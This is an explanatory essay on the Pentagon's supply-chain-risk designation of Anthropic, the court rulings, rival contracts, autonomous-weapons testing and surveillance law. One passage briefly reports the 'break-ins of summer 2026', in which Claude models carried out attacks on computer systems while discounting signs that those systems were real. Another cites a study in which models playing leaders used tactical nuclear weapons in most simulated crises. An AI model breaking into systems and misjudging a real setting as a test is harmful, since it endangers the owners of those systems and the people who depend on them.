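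According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose. If so, accepting the exclusions would have had little effect on its operations at the time, and the real disagreement was over who would decide whether to allow those uses if its plans changed.

Some of the government's factual claims weakened in court. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then said its real concern was that a future version might arrive with altered behaviour. But any supplier could deliver such a version, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The model refusals the government cited most often in the California case happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention,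 which was using the commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that he had no objection to the overseas operation.

The complaint about real-time exceptions is more persuasive. An officer under attack can't wait for a company to approve an exception. A supplier that grants exceptions one at a time does have a say in operations, so a flat prohibition would have been less intrusive.

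The exclusions were also weaker than either side made them sound. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the exclusions on the Pentagon's systems, so it had to trust the Pentagon to comply.

### Two courts and two laws

The government had used two different laws to exclude Anthropic, and the company had to challenge them in different courts.

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
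|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Interim decision | Blocked the government's measures on 26 March | Left the exclusion in force on 8 April |
| Final decision | Mostly for Anthropic, 27 August | For the government by 2–1, 25 September |
| On free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The government excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |

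In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no articulable reason to expect sabotage. She noted that Michael wrote his memo after Hegseth had announced its conclusion, and that officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. But she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and switch to another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch.

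The appeals court gave more weight to deference in wartime. The United States had been at war with Iran since 28 February. In April the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. At the May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

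The 2018 law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read these verbs as not requiring bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words supported the opposite reading.

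If the ruling stands, any supplier that openly enforces a use restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable can lose its place in the whole defence supply chain as well as the contract. Anthropic estimated that the original measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about the label. Few companies would accept that risk for a safety condition. Even Lin's ruling gives them limited protection, because she left open whether a company's restrictions on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech, as Guariglia (2026) points out in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*.

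Both cases may still be open. Lin's ruling permanently bars the government from enforcing the measures she reviewed, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*, while the appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude under the other law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the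 court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The terms rivals accepted

The most obvious objection to a supplier's refusal is that another supplier will do the work. The Pentagon had other advanced models to choose from almost immediately after the blacklisting. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours, xAI had already accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work, and Google reportedly did so in April.

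But OpenAI's contract contained limits too. The extracts OpenAI published allowed all lawful purposes, but barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI would run its models only in the cloud, with its own safety software and with security-cleared employees involved. It argued that the cloud restriction ruled out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on board the weapon. In early March, after public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data.

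That clause addresses the same gap in the law that Amodei had complained about. Anthropic's refusal probably helped bring the clause about by drawing wide attention to the issue that week. The weapons clause is less demanding than Anthropic's, since it forbids only what the law or Pentagon policy already forbids. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken his customer, but he was right that such a clause is only as strong as the policy it refers to.

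OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a different view of a supplier's role, telling employees that they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, but "you don't get to weigh in on that", according to a transcript quoted by Techdirt. But a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### What Pentagon policy already requires

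The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

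The directive requires realistic testing against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. A weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get instructions from an operator. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the military fields it. Some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against very fast attacks are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it when the military need is urgent.

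These requirements are sensible and cover most of what a reliability programme would need to test. But the directive sets no maximum error rate. It is also a departmental policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. A contract that allows "any lawful use" could therefore permit more next year than it does today. OpenAI said it had dealt with this problem by tying its contract to the laws and policies in force when it signed.

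### What reliability research would have to measure

Amodei said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research to make AI reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He didn't say how reliable it would have to be, who would run the tests or what result would end the exclusion.

A weapon can recognise most enemy vehicles and still hit mostly civilian ones if civilian vehicles are much more common. Suppose a drone passes ten missile launchers and 990 civilian vehicles. If it identifies 95% of the launchers and mistakes 2% of the civilian vehicles for launchers, it will attack about ten launchers and 20 civilian vehicles, so two-thirds of its attacks will be mistakes. To show with 95% confidence that it misidentifies fewer than one in 1,000 civilian vehicles, testers would need about 3,000 independent encounters with civilian vehicles and no errors. They would have to repeat much of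 this testing for each kind of terrain and weather.

*Behaviour in unfamiliar conditions.* In 2021 an Air Force general described an experimental target-recognition program that seemed to work well until testers gave it images from a different angle. Its accuracy on those images was about 25%, though it reported 90% confidence. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in one US Army corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, did so about 60% of the time, and under 30% in snow. Current systems are presumably better, but these failures show why an average accuracy score isn't enough. A weapon that is highly confident in a wrong identification will fire instead of referring the decision to a person.

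Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who helped to draft the original directive, recounts a test in which eight US Marines tried to approach a camera trained to detect people. Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. It detected none of the eight. An enemy would have months to find such tricks and a strong reason to make civilian objects look like targets, so the testers should include people whose job is to deceive the weapon.

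In 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Human crews were supervising the Patriots but had little time and few independent ways to check the system's output. Researchers would need to measure how often a human supervisor notices a wrong target in time to override the system, including when communications are poor and the supervisor has been watching a screen for hours.

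Tests of language models published in 2025 and 2026 answer few of these questions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading models play national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. This is a good reason to keep the models away from strategic decisions, but the study did not test whether they can distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. Trials of other autonomous equipment have exposed more basic faults. Reuters reported that in a US Navy exercise off California in 2025, one unmanned boat stalled and another ran into it while officials tried to fix a software fault.

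The most relevant evidence may be the break-ins of summer 2026, when Claude models discounted signs that the systems they were attacking were real. A weapon that mistook a real town for a training range would make the same kind of error. The break-ins support Amodei's claim about his product, though the models' task was very different from operating a weapon.

The research needs both the Pentagon, which has the test ranges, battlefield images and knowledge of enemy tactics, and the developer, which understands how the model was trained and can change it. But Anthropic's exclusion didn't prevent the Pentagon from testing other companies' models, and the Pentagon's own directive required it to test any weapon built with them. Unlike Britain's hold on GM crops, the exclusion created little pressure for research, because the Pentagon could meet its needs through other companies.

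### Human approval in practice

Anthropic's exclusion applies only when no person makes the final decision. It does not cover a system that finds and ranks targets and then waits for an officer to approve a strike, even if the officer has little time to check the targets.

The war with Iran showed how much this leaves out. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven, which Palantir now supplies, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

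The role of AI in the strike is disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026). If the cause was an outdated database entry, the same mistake could have happened without AI.

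The speed of the campaign is still concerning. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and ten teams working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes for each. Staff may have examined many of the targets months earlier, so the time available on the day doesn't show how careful they were. But those earlier checks would be of little use if a building had since become a school.

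Researchers could test whether human approval is a real check by inserting known errors into a simulated target list, varying the time allowed for each decision, and counting how many errors officers catch with and without the software's recommendation. If officers who had two minutes per decision approved nearly every wrong target, the military would have reason to limit the number of strikes each officer may approve in an hour. The study wouldn't require an autonomous weapon, and neither exclusion would prevent it. It would also be more useful in the near term than research on weapons that the Pentagon says it doesn't plan to build with Claude.

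Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses its models. A supplier that doesn't know whether its model helped choose a target can't learn from any mistake the model made or judge whether its contract excludes the right uses.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

A worldwide rule would deal with the problem of rival suppliers. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, called on every country to adopt a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots until states had agreed on rules for them. His proposal covered testing as well as use, so it would have stopped most of the research that could show whether the weapons were safe.

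Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the ban on blinding lasers. Their expert group works by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. In 2023 the group received a mandate to draft the elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The mandate left open whether the agreement would be binding. The UN secretary-general also set 2026 as his target for a binding treaty.

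Under the group's drafts, states would prohibit weapons that they could not use in accordance with the laws of war and would regulate the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long a weapon operates. The drafts call for human judgement and control suited to the circumstances. Like the Pentagon's directive, they specify no error rate.

Countries outside the small group of leading military powers have pushed for faster progress in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In November 2025, one of its committees voted 156 to 5 for a resolution on autonomous weapons, with the United States and Russia among the five opposed. The vote shows that many other governments want rules, but a treaty would achieve much less without the countries most likely to build the weapons.

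The laser precedent is only moderately encouraging, because an inspector could see what a laser was designed to do, whereas a drone that needs human approval to fire may become fully autonomous after a software update, with no visible change. Any treaty would probably need records of who approved each attack, and armies will be reluctant to share them.

### Purchased data and the law

The surveillance exclusion concerns information that the government can often get legally. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week of a person's location records from a phone company. A 1986 law also restricts what phone and internet companies may give the government. But many apps sell location data to brokers, and the law largely allows brokers to sell it to anyone, including federal agencies.

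Agencies have used this gap. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it had bought, and that it had searched Americans' location data five times in two and a half years. In 2023, the director of national intelligence released a report acknowledging that commercial data now covers nearly everyone and includes sensitive facts that intelligence agencies could once get only by targeting a particular person.

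Five searches in two and a half years is not mass surveillance. One reason there were so few may be that an analyst has to combine records from different sources and decide what they mean. Amodei argues that AI removes this obstacle, so a law that gave adequate protection when analysis took so much work no longer does.

Research supports his main point. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could link anonymous online accounts to real people or to other accounts. Their system extracted clues from a person's posts, searched for likely matches and then reasoned about the best candidates. At a setting where 90% of its matches were correct, it found up to 68% of the people it was looking for, while the best older method found almost none.

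If the system did equally well on 10,000 people, it would correctly identify 6,800 and wrongly identify about 750. Its accuracy would probably fall in a population the size of the United States, where more people resemble one another. Some of the test accounts also belonged to people who had publicly linked their profiles, though the researchers removed those links. People trying to hide may reveal less. But a government could add purchased location records to the text. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye and colleagues found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of the 1.5 million people in a phone dataset.

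Lawmakers can use research like this to learn how much protection anonymity still offers and which data are the most revealing. It can also help with one technical part of Anthropic's objection, the company's warning to the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Engineers could build a filter for Americans' records and measure how many it misses.

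However, no such result could end the exclusion under its own terms. As with police face searches, better technology makes the main worry worse. The condition for lifting the exclusion is legal, and Congress or the courts would have to meet it.

In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have barred intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Biden administration opposed it, arguing that American agencies would lose access to data that foreign governments and private companies could still buy. The bill died at the end of that Congress without a Senate vote. Supporters then sought to add a similar rule to the renewal of a foreign surveillance law that was due to expire in April 2026. In 2025 Montana became the first state to bar its own agencies from making such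 purchases, but states can't impose that rule on the Pentagon.

The administration's objection shows that people in both parties defend the gap, and it has some merit. If a Chinese agency can buy data on the movements of American soldiers, forbidding the FBI to buy the same data doesn't protect anyone from China. But a foreign government can't arrest Americans at home or audit their taxes, so there is good reason to restrict their own government more tightly. A law that also stopped brokers from selling the data would address the objection better than a limit on federal buyers alone.

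### Whether a company should set these limits

Anthropic has a better claim to set the limit on weapons than the limit on surveillance, because it knows how its models fail. Amodei based his proposals in a January email to the Pentagon on this knowledge. Similarly, an engine maker may refuse to supply an engine for an aircraft that is too heavy for it. The refusal takes no military decision away from the buyer, who can disagree and go elsewhere.

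The company can explain what surveillance its models make possible, but it has no special knowledge of how to balance privacy against security. Its refusal is mainly a matter of conscience. Companies are entitled to turn down work for that reason, and the public might be glad that one did. But the refusal protects the public only as long as the company's leaders keep their views and are able to act on them, and voters have no say in either.

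The government's argument about accountability therefore supports legislation better than it supports "any lawful use", because the executive branch writes much of the policy that determines what is lawful for the military. Congress could require a warrant for purchased data and write the testing requirements of Directive 3000.09 into law, with a published limit on errors. The Pentagon's preferred clause would then impose the same restrictions on every supplier, and Anthropic would have much less reason to insist on its own.
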